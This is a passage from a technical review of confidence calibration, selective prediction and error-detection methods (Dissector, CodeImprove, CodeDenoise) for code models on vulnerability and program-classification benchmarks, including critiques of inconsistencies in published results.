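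| True state | Accepted as vulnerable | Accepted as clean | Deferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Clean | 18 | 770 | 182 | 970 |
| Total | 24 | 782 | 194 | 1,000 |

Of the 806 accepted labels, 30 are wrong. This 3.7% error rate would meet a 5% target, but a program that labeled every function clean would have an error rate of 3% and need no reviewer. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) makes the same objection to accuracy-based curves on unbalanced data and plots precision and recall against coverage instead.

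Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend tracking a "false-safe rate" for security tasks but do not give a formula, and the choice of denominator matters. Here the system accepts 782 functions as clean, and 12 of them, or 1.5%, are vulnerable. Those 12 are also 40% of the 30 vulnerable functions. A developer can use the 1.5% to judge how much to trust one "clean" label, while a security team can use the 40% to see how many of its flaws the system lets through. Recall among the accepted labels is 6 in 18, which leaves out the 12 vulnerable functions that the system deferred to the reviewer, who could still miss the flaws.

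A team can set its threshold to limit the 40% figure directly by applying the same binomial equation to the vulnerable validation functions alone. To show that fewer than 5% of vulnerable functions pass as clean, with δ = 0.05 and a threshold fixed in advance, the team needs at least 59 vulnerable functions, none of which pass. If 3% of the code is vulnerable, finding 59 of them requires correctly labelling about 2,000 functions from the project where the team will use the classifier.

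## Experiments on the models' confidence

On randomly split benchmarks, the encoders' confidence is a weak but usable guide to which predictions are wrong. Accepting only the most confident half of CodeBERT's predictions on Devign would raise accuracy from 63% to roughly 75%. Recalibration can make the probabilities right on average, but nearly the same predictions would be accepted. Unfamiliar code is a bigger problem because accuracy can fall sharply while confidence barely changes.

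### Confidence compared with a constant

Zhou, Sha and Peng (2024), in *On Calibration of Pre-trained Code Models*, tested five pre-trained code models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on four tasks. Their published code lists the tasks as defect detection, clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing), predicting exception types, and classifying programs by the problem they solve. Zhou, Sha and Peng found that such models can be overconfident, and that temperature scaling and label smoothing both helped on data like the training data.

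*Beyond Confidence* gives more detailed figures for Devign and CodeChef. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 13 scores on the three encoders and four larger models. They fitted each calibrator on validation predictions and applied it once to the test set. Before recalibration, CodeBERT's maximum probability had an ECE of 14.6% on Devign and 9.7% on CodeChef. If CodeBERT was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on Devign was about 78%, compared with an accuracy of 63%.

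If a model's confidence always equalled its overall accuracy a, its Brier score would be a(1 − a). The table compares the published scores with this baseline. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset and model | Constant confidence | Maximum probability | Maximum probability after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, CodeBERT | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.217 |
| Devign, RoBERTa | 0.236 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
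| Devign, GraphCodeBERT | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.217 |
| CodeChef, CodeBERT | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| CodeChef, RoBERTa | 0.147 | 0.133 | 0.127 |

On Devign, the raw probabilities of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scored worse than the constant. A developer who assumed that every CodeBERT prediction had a 63% chance of being right would have been better informed than one who relied on CodeBERT's own probabilities. After recalibration, both models did better than the constant, but CodeBERT's score was only 6% better on Devign, compared with 14% on CodeChef. Devign's many wrong labels may explain part of the difference.

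The captions of the paper's two sets of Brier scores appear to be swapped, and the table corrects this. The values under "defect prediction" match the range that Rathnasuriya and Yang give in the text for vulnerability detection, and vice versa. The table leaves out GraphCodeBERT on CodeChef because its published scores are all identical to RoBERTa's.

### An ECE of 72%, and how it fell to 0.1%

Across all scores and models, ECE ranged from 1.8% to 48.7% on Devign and reached 72.1% on CodeChef. The 72.1% is for CodeBERT's mutual information, which measures disagreement using the same formula as BALD. Low mutual information should mean a safe prediction, so the highest ECE values don't mean that the models were extremely overconfident.

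CodeBERT is right on 84.4% of the CodeChef programs, so an ECE of 72.1% suggests that the scores averaged about 0.12. That is plausible as a measure of disagreement, but very low as a measure of confidence for a model this accurate. Rathnasuriya and Yang planned to subtract disagreement scores from one before using them as confidence, but they seem not to have done so here. If so, the 72.1% is a result of the score's direction and scale, and can't be used to judge CodeBERT.

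Isotonic regression cut this ECE to 0.10%, but the largest gap in any bin was also 0.10%, as happens when all 6,764 predictions fall into one bin. The recalibrated Brier score was 0.132, the same as the constant's. The calibrator apparently detected almost no relation between mutual information and correctness, so it gave nearly every prediction a confidence of about 84%. These confidences were accurate on average but useless for deciding which labels to check.

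The AUARC confirms this. For recalibrated mutual information, it was between 0.772 and 0.843 across the models, whose accuracies range from 0.762 to 0.854, so random rejection would do about as well. Rathnasuriya and Yang use the same score with DeepSeek-Coder to illustrate bucket collapse, in which isotonic regression creates ties.

The constant baseline also indicates that the duplicated CodeChef column probably contains RoBERTa's figures, printed twice. Recalibrated mutual information has a Brier score of 0.147 in that column, which is what a constant would get at RoBERTa's accuracy of 82.2%. At GraphCodeBERT's accuracy of 85.4%, a constant would get 0.125. The paper therefore has no usable Brier scores for GraphCodeBERT on CodeChef.

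### Recalibrating the more useful scores

CodeBERT's entropy is a better test of recalibration because it carries information about errors. On Devign, isotonic regression reduced its ECE from 12.9% to 2.2%, while its AUARC stayed near 0.754. The theory predicts this result, apart from the effect of ties.

Platt scaling often brought the ECE on Devign down to between 0.4% and 8.6%, and isotonic regression to between 0.9% and 4.2%. Temperature scaling did worse, raising the ECE of CodeBERT's maximum probability from 14.6% to 20.3% on Devign and from 9.7% to 11.4% on CodeChef. Rathnasuriya and Yang used the variant described in the previous section, so these results are not evidence against the standard method. Zhou, Sha and Peng's positive result for temperature scaling makes it more likely that the variant caused the poor results.

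A low average error (ECE) can also hide large errors at particular confidence levels. For CodeBERT's maximum probability on Devign, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin was 24.1 points before recalibration and 12.5 points after the best of the three methods. On CodeChef, it fell from 37.7 to 13.1 points. A team that uses a cutoff such as 90% should therefore check accuracy near that cutoff.

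The gap in the worst bin is a noisy measure, though. For GraphCodeBERT's margin on Devign, it rose from 48.5 to 83.3 points even with the best of the three calibrators. A gap that large most likely comes from a bin with only a few predictions.

### The contradictory AUCs in CodeImprove

Ranking matters more than calibration when deciding which labels to check. In *CodeImprove*, before proposing their own detector (covered in the next section), Rathnasuriya and colleagues measured how well ten existing scores separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The AUCs ranged from 0.391 to 0.624, and they concluded that the scores were ineffective for code.

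The Devign results should be read with caution. With two labels, the first six scores in this table depend only on the highest probability, p₁:

| Score | CodeBERT | RoBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.552 | 0.574 | 0.455 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.420 | 0.572 | 0.442 |
| Least confidence (1 − p₁) | 0.589 | 0.452 | 0.558 |
| Margin | 0.473 | 0.521 | 0.489 |
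| Ratio | 0.464 | 0.521 | 0.486 |
| Entropy | 0.414 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.617 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.507 |

All six scores rank the predictions in the same order or exactly the reverse, so if one has an AUC of 0.552, each of the others must have 0.552 or 0.448. None of the three columns fits this rule.

Reading some scores in the wrong direction explains part of the problem. Reversing a score turns an AUC of 0.414 into 0.586, so CodeBERT's entropy, least confidence and temperature-scaled probability would all have AUCs between 0.58 and 0.59. But its maximum probability would still have an AUC of 0.552, and its margin and ratio would have AUCs of about 0.53. These six AUCs cannot all come from one set of model outputs. Rathnasuriya and colleagues may have used different training runs or processed some scores incorrectly.

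Direction also affects the lowest AUC in the study, 0.391 for RoBERTa's entropy on CodeChef. Reversing that score raises the AUC to 0.609, one of the better results. If every score were used in its better direction, the AUCs would range from about 0.51 to 0.62 instead of 0.39 to 0.62, which is still poor but never worse than guessing.

Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so on Devign the maximum probability, the margin and the ratio should all give the same Brier score. *CodeImprove* fails this test, but in the later study, *Beyond Confidence*, all three give 0.2173 for CodeBERT, 0.2239 for RoBERTa and 0.2165 for GraphCodeBERT. This agreement makes the later study's Devign results more trustworthy, despite its errors elsewhere.

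### How much selective prediction gains

*Beyond Confidence* reports AUARC values from 0.681 to 0.754 on Devign, with CodeBERT scoring highest. CodeBERT's score represents about 42% of the possible gain from random rejection (0.633) to perfect rejection (0.922).

On CodeChef, the stronger confidence scores had AUARCs of 0.915 to 0.928. If one of the encoders achieved the highest value, it corresponds to 55% to 66% of the possible gain, depending on the encoder. Confidence therefore seems to work better on CodeChef than on Devign, which is consistent with the Brier scores.

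A rough conversion makes the AUARC comparable with the AUCs from *CodeImprove*. Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line from the most confident prediction to the least confident. Then the accuracy of the more confident half equals the AUARC, and

AUC = 1/2 + (AUARC − a) / (3a(1 − a))

For CodeBERT on Devign, this gives an AUC of about 0.67. The Brier scores give a second estimate. The difference between the Brier score of a constant confidence and that of the recalibrated confidence is roughly the variance of the recalibrated confidence. With the same straight line, that difference implies an AUC of 0.65.

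Both estimates are well above the 0.552 in *CodeImprove*. The two studies trained CodeBERT separately, but a difference this large more likely comes from the problems in the earlier table.

An AUC of about 0.65 is enough to sort a review queue but not to automate decisions. If accuracy falls linearly from the most to the least confident label, even the most confident fifth of CodeBERT's Devign labels would be only 80–83% accurate. Accepting fewer labels might raise accuracy but would make it hard to measure. The most confident 5% of the test set is 137 functions, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points at 85% accuracy. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that accuracy-rejection curves became jagged when so few labels were accepted, because a few errors or ties can change the result.

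### Dropout and ensembles

In *CodeImprove*, Monte Carlo dropout had the highest AUC in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and was 0.001 behind in the other. Its AUCs also varied unusually little, from 0.607 to 0.624. The later study found a much smaller advantage. On Devign, the share of dropout runs that agreed on CodeBERT's label had a recalibrated Brier score of 0.216, compared with 0.217 for the maximum probability of a single run. On CodeChef, the scores were 0.111 and 0.113. For a team that has already recalibrated its model, this gain may not justify running the model many times on every function.

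Deep ensembles improved calibration more than ranking. On Devign, Rathnasuriya and Yang measured confidence as the share of ensemble members that voted for the winning label. Without recalibration, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin was 3.7 points for CodeBERT, 8.0 for RoBERTa and 5.2 for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 19 to 25 points for the maximum probability. The CodeBERT ensemble's Brier score was 0.217, the same as for a single model after isotonic regression. An ensemble can therefore replace the calibrator, but a calibrator takes far less compute than fine-tuning several copies of the model.

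The ensemble results on CodeChef are less encouraging. RoBERTa's vote share had a Brier score of 0.396 before recalibration and 0.147 afterwards, which is no better than giving every prediction the same confidence. The votes of a working ensemble of 82% accurate models would probably carry some information, so something may have gone wrong in training or combining the models.

### Larger models

The four larger models were less accurate than the encoders on CodeChef and no better on Devign, but their probabilities were more realistic. On Devign, the worst-bin gap for their raw maximum probability was between 4.0 and 13.1 points, much smaller than for any encoder. The reason may be that Rathnasuriya and Yang trained only a small set of added weights, as their hardware suggests, which would have given the models less opportunity to become overconfident on the training examples.

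Better calibration did not bring better ranking. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, report these AUCs for separating correct and wrong labels in vulnerability detection:

| Score | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Entropy | 0.617 | 0.616 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.621 | 0.615 |
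| Ensemble variance | 0.580 | 0.559 |

Maximum probability and entropy give nearly the same AUCs, as expected with two labels. The method used to estimate CodeBERT's AUC from Brier scores gives 0.64 and 0.62 for the two larger models, close to the published 0.621 and 0.615, which supports the CodeBERT estimate. CodeBERT's confidence therefore probably predicts errors at least as well as that of models 56 times its size.

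In *Beyond Confidence*, dropout did not change these models' AUCs and barely changed their Brier scores. This is probably because the larger models have little or no active dropout, so repeated runs give nearly identical outputs. A team that tries Monte Carlo dropout on such a model should first check that the predictions vary between runs, since identical predictions would not be a sign of reliability.

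### Estimating correctness from the raw label scores

One experiment did more than rescale the confidence. In *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026), Rathnasuriya and Yang trained a small regression model to estimate whether a prediction is correct from the label scores that go into the softmax. These scores contain information that the highest probability leaves out, so the estimator, unlike ordinary recalibration of the confidence, can change the order of the predictions. They tested it on defect prediction:

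| Method | DeepSeek-Coder, Brier | DeepSeek-Coder, ECE | Qwen2.5-Coder, Brier | Qwen2.5-Coder, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.130 | 2.9% | 0.137 | 2.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.131 | 3.5% | 0.137 | 2.3% |
| Platt scaling | 0.134 | 5.6% | 0.140 | 5.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.130 | 1.5% | 0.137 | 1.6% |
| Estimator using label scores | 0.098 | 1.2% | 0.089 | 1.1% |

Both models were already well calibrated, and Platt scaling made their calibration worse. Isotonic regression improved the ECE but left the Brier score unchanged. The estimator reduced the Brier score by a quarter for DeepSeek-Coder and by a third for Qwen2.5-Coder. Since there was little calibration error to remove, most of this improvement must come from better separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

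At 80% coverage, accuracy was above 90%, compared with about 80% and 78% on all the programs. This is the most promising result for a score based only on the model's final outputs. But Rathnasuriya and Yang do not state which predictions they used to train the estimator, and any overlap with the test set would inflate these results. They also give no results for the encoders or for Devign, where the labels are noisier and there are only two scores to use.

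### Commit-level defect prediction

Confidence is unreliable in just-in-time defect prediction too. Among three techniques for classifying commits, ECE ranged from 2% to 35%, so a team cannot assume that a predicted risk of 30% means that three in ten such commits contain a defect.

A low ECE is also easier to achieve on commits than on Devign, because few commits introduce defects. On the Java data used to test *CCT5*, a program that gave every commit an 8.5% risk would have an ECE close to zero without ranking any commit above another.

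### Confidence on unfamiliar code

Neither *CodeImprove*'s comparison of standard scores nor *Beyond Confidence* tested the encoders on data from a new source. The results therefore apply only to new functions from QEMU and FFmpeg and to new contest programs from the same collection. Rathnasuriya and Yang expect uncertainty estimates to get worse as code changes, but leave the question to future work.

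In several of Zhou, Sha and Peng's tests on shifted data, the models became more overconfident, and both temperature scaling and label smoothing became less effective. In Desai and Durrett's experiment with English text, label smoothing worked better on the harder dataset, but it cannot adjust to a drop in accuracy that varies by project.

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, measured the gap directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder to tell vulnerable C and C++ functions from their fixes. The test set included new projects, later vulnerabilities and new kinds of fix. They then sorted the 1,690 test functions into ten equal groups by how much they differed from the training code. (The section on comparing new code with past code explains how they measured this.)

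| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar group | 68.0% | About 81% | About 13 points |
| Least familiar group | 53.9% | About 78% | About 24 points |

Accuracy was 14 points lower in the least familiar group than in the most familiar one, but confidence was only three points lower. Although each group has just 169 functions, chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference in accuracy. A confidence threshold would probably accept almost as many labels in the least familiar group as in the most familiar one, even though 46% of all labels in the least familiar group are wrong, compared with 32% in the most familiar. Ievtushenko and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for CodeBERT's own confidence.

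Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, tested whether confidence can identify unfamiliar inputs, regardless of whether the model labels them correctly. They used several classification tasks, including Devign, and measured the chance that a shifted input has lower confidence than a familiar one. With maximum probability as the measure of confidence, this chance was 51.6% for RoBERTa, 55.2% for CodeBERT and 54.6% for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 50% for guessing.

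A threshold on the maximum probability therefore flags very few shifted inputs. When set to keep 95% of the familiar inputs, it rejected between 5.5% and 7.8% of the shifted ones, depending on the kind of shift. Rejecting 5% of inputs at random would catch about 5% of them.

Weak detection of a shift is not always a fault, because a model's confidence need not fall if it still labels the shifted code correctly. In some of Shi and colleagues' tests, accuracy even rose on the shifted code. On one set of Python programs, however, unusual syntax lowered accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points. Shi and colleagues contrast this drop with the weak detection of syntax shifts, where even the best of nine detectors scored below 59%. The comparison is suggestive, but the detection scores are averages that include datasets where the shift did little harm, so they do not measure how well confidence worked on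 the programs that the models got wrong.

For Devign, Shi and colleagues created the shift by rewriting the test functions without changing what they do. After syntax changes, CodeBERT's recall rose by 36.6 points and its precision fell by 18.1, but its F1 fell by only 0.2. CodeBERT must have flagged far more functions, even though the correct labels had not changed. A team tracking only F1 would miss this, and the average detection results give little reason to think that the model's confidence would reveal it.

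A simple precaution is to compare the share of functions that a model flags in new code with the share it flags in its validation set. A large difference is a reason to check a labelled sample before relying on the old threshold. It does not show which predictions are wrong, since the new project may have more or fewer vulnerabilities.

*X-LocVul* (2026), a study of a system that detects, locates and explains C and C++ vulnerabilities, found that a threshold chosen on code from one period could become unusable on code from another, even though the scores still ranked functions better than chance. It recommends storing each threshold with the data used to set it, the expected share of vulnerable functions, the acceptable number of false alarms and the date of the last check. When monitoring shows that the code has changed, the team should recalibrate on newly labelled examples and keep the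 test set separate.

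## Detectors that read the model's inner layers

The confidence scores in the previous section use only a model's final output. Two detectors, Dissector and CodeImprove, also check whether the encoder's inner layers support the predicted label. Their published AUCs for separating right labels from wrong ones range from 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the best standard score in the same study. The Devign figures are hard to believe because they imply that reversing every label CodeImprove flags would raise CodeBERT's accuracy from 63% to 80%.

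### Comparing each layer with the final label

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *DISSECTOR*, started from the idea that a network should become steadily more confident as a manageable input passes through its layers, while an input beyond its abilities should produce confused guesses along the way. On image classifiers, Dissector had an average AUC of 0.89 and added 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input. Rathnasuriya and colleagues adapted the method to code for CodeImprove, which works as follows:

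1. Fine-tune the encoder as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Take the vectors that leave layer k and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. CodeImprove also applies dropout to these vectors, to make the small classifiers more varied.
3. Repeat this for other layers. Each small classifier takes 15 to 21 minutes to train.
4. For a new function, record the encoder's final label and the probabilities from every small classifier.
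5. Score how strongly each layer supports the final label, and average the scores.

Let pₖ be the probability that layer k's classifier gives to the encoder's final label, and rₖ the highest probability it gives to any other label. Dissector's score for the layer is pₖ / (pₖ + rₖ). CodeImprove's definition has separate cases for layers that agree and disagree with the final label, but on the most natural reading both reduce to

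vₖ = 2pₖ − rₖ

The validity score of the whole prediction is the weighted average

V = Σₖ wₖvₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where the weights wₖ usually grow with depth.

With two labels, rₖ is 1 − pₖ, so Dissector's layer score is pₖ and CodeImprove's is 3pₖ − 1. Suppose the encoder labels `read_sample` "vulnerable", and classifiers on layers 3, 6 and 9 give that label probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.55. CodeImprove's scores for these layers are −0.40, −0.10 and 0.65. If each weight equals the layer's number, V is 0.225.

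CodeImprove flags a Devign function when V is below 0.3, so it would flag this one. A V of 0.3 corresponds to an average pₖ of 43%, so when a Devign function is flagged, the inner layers on average give the opposite label a higher probability.

On CodeChef, the threshold is 0.2, and a layer that agrees with the final label always scores at least 0.25. CodeImprove therefore flags a program only if at least one layer favours another label. The minimum-finding program from the first section, which CodeBERT mislabelled, had a V of 0.022.

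### The published AUCs

The project website of Rathnasuriya and colleagues compares Dissector with CodeImprove, and also includes a version of CodeImprove without dropout:

| Dataset and model | Dissector | CodeImprove without dropout | CodeImprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, CodeBERT | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.876 |
| Devign, RoBERTa | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Devign, GraphCodeBERT | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.781 |
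| CodeChef, CodeBERT | 0.889 | 0.891 | 0.911 |
| CodeChef, RoBERTa | 0.828 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| CodeChef, GraphCodeBERT | 0.873 | 0.898 | 0.909 |

Most of the advantage over standard scores comes from reading the model's inner layers, since Dissector achieves it without CodeImprove's dropout. The dropout adds only 0.006 to 0.026.

### Reversing the flagged answers

At its chosen threshold, CodeImprove flagged 70.4% of CodeBERT's mispredictions on Devign and 13.7% of its correct predictions. Applied to the 2,732 test functions, those shares give roughly these counts:

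| CodeBERT's label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 235 | 1,479 | 1,714 |
| Wrong | 717 | 301 | 1,018 |
| Total | 952 | 1,780 | 2,732 |

Devign has only two labels, so reversing a wrong prediction makes it right. Reversing all 952 flagged predictions would correct 717 and make the other 235 wrong. CodeBERT would then match 1,479 + 717 = 2,196 of the true labels, or 80.4%. The reversal needs no extra computation, and it works on new code as long as the detector never uses the true label.

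We can make a similar estimate for the other models from their AUCs if we assume that the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. For CodeBERT, an AUC of 0.876 then implies a best accuracy of 80.4%, which agrees with the count above.

| Model on Devign | Original accuracy | Accuracy on its own training functions | Accuracy implied by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
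| CodeBERT | 62.7% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.6% | 71.3% | About 76% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 62.4% | 70.5% | About 73% |

The training accuracies can be calculated because Rathnasuriya and colleagues report their gains as a share of the gap between training and test accuracy. For all three models, the labels for unseen functions would, after reversal, be more accurate than the model's own labels for its training functions.

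Other results make 80.4% look just as unlikely. The best of the seven models that Rathnasuriya and Yang fine-tuned on Devign reached 64.3%. As calculated earlier, label errors limit even a perfect detector of real flaws to about 65–76%. A classifier could exceed that limit by learning patterns in how the dataset was labelled, but no result shows these encoders doing so to that extent.

The argument can also be turned round to give a limit on the AUC. Suppose a classifier has accuracy a, and no threshold on the detector's score makes reversal worthwhile. If T is the share of wrong labels flagged and F the share of right ones, then (1 − a)T can never exceed aF. That keeps the curve of T against F below a straight line, and the area under it is at most

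AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − a) / (2a)

The limit is 0.70 for CodeBERT's accuracy of 62.7%, and would be 0.73 if reversal could raise accuracy to 64.3%. An error detector with an AUC of 0.88 on Devign is therefore also a far better vulnerability detector than any of the seven models.

This limit doesn't apply to CodeChef, which has four labels, so flagging a prediction as wrong still leaves three possible labels. The AUCs of 0.91 to 0.92 on CodeChef could therefore be correct without implying a much better classifier.

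### What could explain the result

The inner layers may contain information that the final output loses. Rathnasuriya and colleagues cite research in which shallower layers of code models did better than deeper ones on some tasks. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) found something similar in larger models that judge whether programs are correct. In gpt-oss, one of these models, the probability of answering "yes" separated correct from incorrect programs with an AUC of 0.68, or 0.73 after reasoning. Methods trained on the model's internal vectors beat both. Lbath and Amini's classifier, described earlier, also beat the language models' own answers, by 7 to 9 points.

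But those language models had not been fine-tuned to give the answer, whereas every layer of CodeBERT had been trained on Devign's labels. It would be odd if a small classifier on a frozen middle layer recovered 17 points that full fine-tuning had missed. Its predictions would also have to differ from the model's final label on more than a third of the test functions and be correct in 75% of those cases.

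A second possibility is that the score used the true label. CodeImprove's formula compares the two highest probabilities "if lₓ is correct", where lₓ is the encoder's final label, and uses a different comparison if it is incorrect. Read literally, "correct" means that the final label matches the dataset's label. The detector would then need the true label to estimate whether the model's prediction was right, so nobody could use it on new code. "Correct" could instead mean only that the layer's own top label is lₓ, which is the reading behind the formula 2pₖ − rₖ.

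The website's results support the second reading. With two labels, Dissector's pₖ and CodeImprove's 3pₖ − 1 rank predictions in the same order, even after averaging over layers with the same weights. Without dropout, the two methods should therefore have identical AUCs on Devign and different ones on CodeChef, which is the pattern in the table. Using the true label would have made the Devign AUCs differ. If a layer gave the final label a probability of 0.9, the literal formula would score it 1.7 when the label was right and 0.9 when it was wrong, which would raise CodeImprove's AUC above Dissector's.

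So the formula itself probably doesn't use the true label. The high AUCs remain unexplained, because Dissector's 0.850 for CodeBERT already implies about 78% accuracy after reversal. A mistake affecting both detectors, such as training the small classifiers on some of the test functions, could explain them, but there is no direct evidence of one. The difference between 0.828 and 0.903 for RoBERTa on CodeChef is also surprisingly large for such similar formulas.

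A simple test is to train the small classifiers on Devign's training set and measure their combined accuracy on the test set. If it is near 80%, the classifiers are a major improvement in vulnerability detection and should replace the output layer. The published AUCs cannot be right if it is near 63%. *Beyond Confidence* used the same encoders and datasets, but its 13 scores include neither Dissector nor CodeImprove's validity score.

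### An earlier test of Dissector on code

The closest thing to a replication is *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and Yang, 2021), which predates CodeImprove and shares an author with it. Li, Chen and Yang tested Dissector on two Java tasks, predicting a method's name from its body and filling in missing code. They measured how well Dissector's score identified errors on familiar code, and how well it separated familiar code from code from other authors, other projects or later versions.

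| Task and score | AUC for errors | AUC for shifted code |
|---|---|---|
| Method names, Dissector | 0.73–0.94 | 0.50–0.66 |
| Method names, maximum probability | 0.56–0.87 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Missing code, Dissector | 0.61–0.64 | 0.49–0.55 |
| Missing code, maximum probability | 0.84–0.86 | 0.47–0.59 |

Dissector worked well on method names but badly on missing code, where the network had only one fully connected layer and therefore gave it little to compare. Li and colleagues concluded that such methods need a deeper network. The encoders are deeper, with twelve layers. These results make high AUCs on CodeChef more plausible, but they are weak evidence about Devign because both Java tasks have many possible answers and the reversal argument does not apply to either.

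Dissector did little better than chance at recognising shifted code. On one new project, the accuracy of name prediction fell from 55% to 28%, yet Dissector's AUC for telling that project from the original one was only 0.66. Agreement between layers may reveal errors, but it is not a test of whether code is unfamiliar. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* also warns that the best layer on familiar programs may not be the best after a shift, so a team that chose its layers or weights on old code would have to check them again.

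### Rewriting flagged code until the layers agree

CodeImprove does not reverse flagged labels. It rewrites the code and lets the encoder label the new version, taking advantage of the encoders' sensitivity to harmless edits. It has 15 kinds of rewrite:

- renaming variables and functions;
- converting between `for`, `while` and `do` loops;
- restructuring `if`, `else if` and `switch` statements;
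- changing expressions, such as `a < b` to `b > a`, `i++` to `i = i + 1`, or `0` to `8 - 8`;
- splitting declarations, reordering independent statements and adding code that never runs;
- deleting comments and debugging output.

A genetic algorithm searches for a good combination of rewrites. It applies each rewrite to the flagged function, calculates V for every version and keeps the half with the highest V. It then applies further sequences of rewrites to those versions, along with some random changes. The search stops after three rounds or when a version's V passes the threshold. If no version passes, the algorithm keeps the original function. For the minimum-finding program, V rose to 0.738 and CodeBERT's label became correct.

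| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagged errors corrected | Right labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, CodeBERT | 62.7% | 71.5% | 39.9% | 2.6% |
| Devign, RoBERTa | 61.6% | 68.8% | 36.2% | 2.0% |
| Devign, GraphCodeBERT | 62.4% | 65.3% | 23.1% | 1.9% |
| CodeChef, CodeBERT | 82.0% | 84.5% | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| CodeChef, RoBERTa | 80.0% | 82.9% | 32.2% | 1.0% |
| CodeChef, GraphCodeBERT | 81.9% | 83.5% | 27.2% | 1.4% |

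Another table in the paper lists the share of correct labels changed to wrong ones for CodeBERT on Devign as 4.5%, but 2.6% fits the published accuracy better. Correcting 39.9% of 717 flagged errors gains 286 functions, and changing 2.6% of 1,714 correct labels to wrong ones loses 45, for a net gain of 241. The published rise in accuracy from 62.7% to 71.5% corresponds to 240 functions.

The genetic search improved CodeBERT's accuracy on Devign more than two simpler methods did. Random rewriting raised it only to 64.9%, and hill climbing, which tries one change at a time, only to 63.8%. But reversing the flagged predictions would gain twice as many correct predictions as the genetic search, 482 against 241. Reversal would help even where the search failed to change the label, because about 431 of those 621 labels were wrong.

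Rewriting is also slow, taking 50 to 59 seconds per input. At 52 seconds each, rewriting the 952 flagged Devign functions would take nearly 14 hours.

Some of the rewrites do not preserve behaviour. Deleting a `printf` that looks like debugging output changes what a contest program prints, and a forgotten `printf` may be the reason the site rejected the program. In two examples on the project website, the loop condition `t--` becomes `t = t - 1`. The original condition tests `t` before subtracting one, while the new one tests it afterwards, so the loop runs one time fewer and skips the last test case. In both examples the encoder's new label matched the original program's verdict, but the site might have judged the rewritten program differently.

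The renaming step may also use true labels. It chooses names according to the encoder's score for a label y, which is the true label on the website but the encoder's prediction in the paper. If the program follows the website, it picks names that favour the right answer, which would inflate the gains. The released code should show which label it uses.

### CodeDenoise: changing only the names

*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes CodeDenoise, which is faster and does not need classifiers on the inner layers. CodeDenoise makes several copies of a program, each with one randomly renamed identifier. If the model's most common label for the copies differs from its label for the original program, CodeDenoise flags the original label as a likely error.

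CodeDenoise then ranks the identifiers by how much attention the classifier gives them. Starting from the top, it hides each identifier and generates a replacement with a second model, a CodeBERT fine-tuned only on training programs that the classifier labelled correctly. It stops as soon as the classifier's label changes, and returns the new label.

On half of CodeChef's test set, CodeDenoise raised accuracy from 85.7% to 88.7% for CodeBERT and from 84.4% to 88.7% for GraphCodeBERT. Further fine-tuning on the other half, using its labels, raised CodeBERT's accuracy only to 86.0%. Across all the tasks in the study, CodeDenoise averaged 0.48 seconds per input.

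The flagging step is essential. When Tian and colleagues applied the renaming to every CodeChef program, 13.3% of the correct labels became wrong, compared with 0.28% when they applied it only to flagged programs.

CodeBERT's figures imply that about 109 errors were corrected and only 7 correct labels were made wrong. That ratio is surprisingly good. If most single renamings change a program's label, the classifier was probably close to undecided, and one might expect the original label to be right nearly as often as the new one. Perhaps the original names were misleading. The flagging step already finds the most common label among the renamed copies, so returning that label would be a useful comparison, but it is not among the four variants that Tian and colleagues tested. The reversal test cannot be applied to CodeDenoise because none of their six datasets has only two labels.

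### Changing the vectors instead of the code

In *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang leave the source text alone and change the encoder's internal vector h for a flagged function. They move it in the direction that raises the validity score, while limiting how far it can go. One step of such a method can be written

h′ = h + η ∇V(h), with ‖h′ − h‖ ≤ ε

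where ∇V(h) is the direction in which V rises fastest, η sets the step size and ε is the limit.

| Method on Devign | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.4% | 63.0% | – |
| Rewriting the code | 71.5% | 65.3% | 50–59 seconds |
| Changing the vector | 76.8% | 68.3% | 2–3 seconds |

The middle row repeats CodeImprove's results, which started from slightly lower accuracies, so the comparison is approximate. Rathnasuriya and Yang call these results preliminary.

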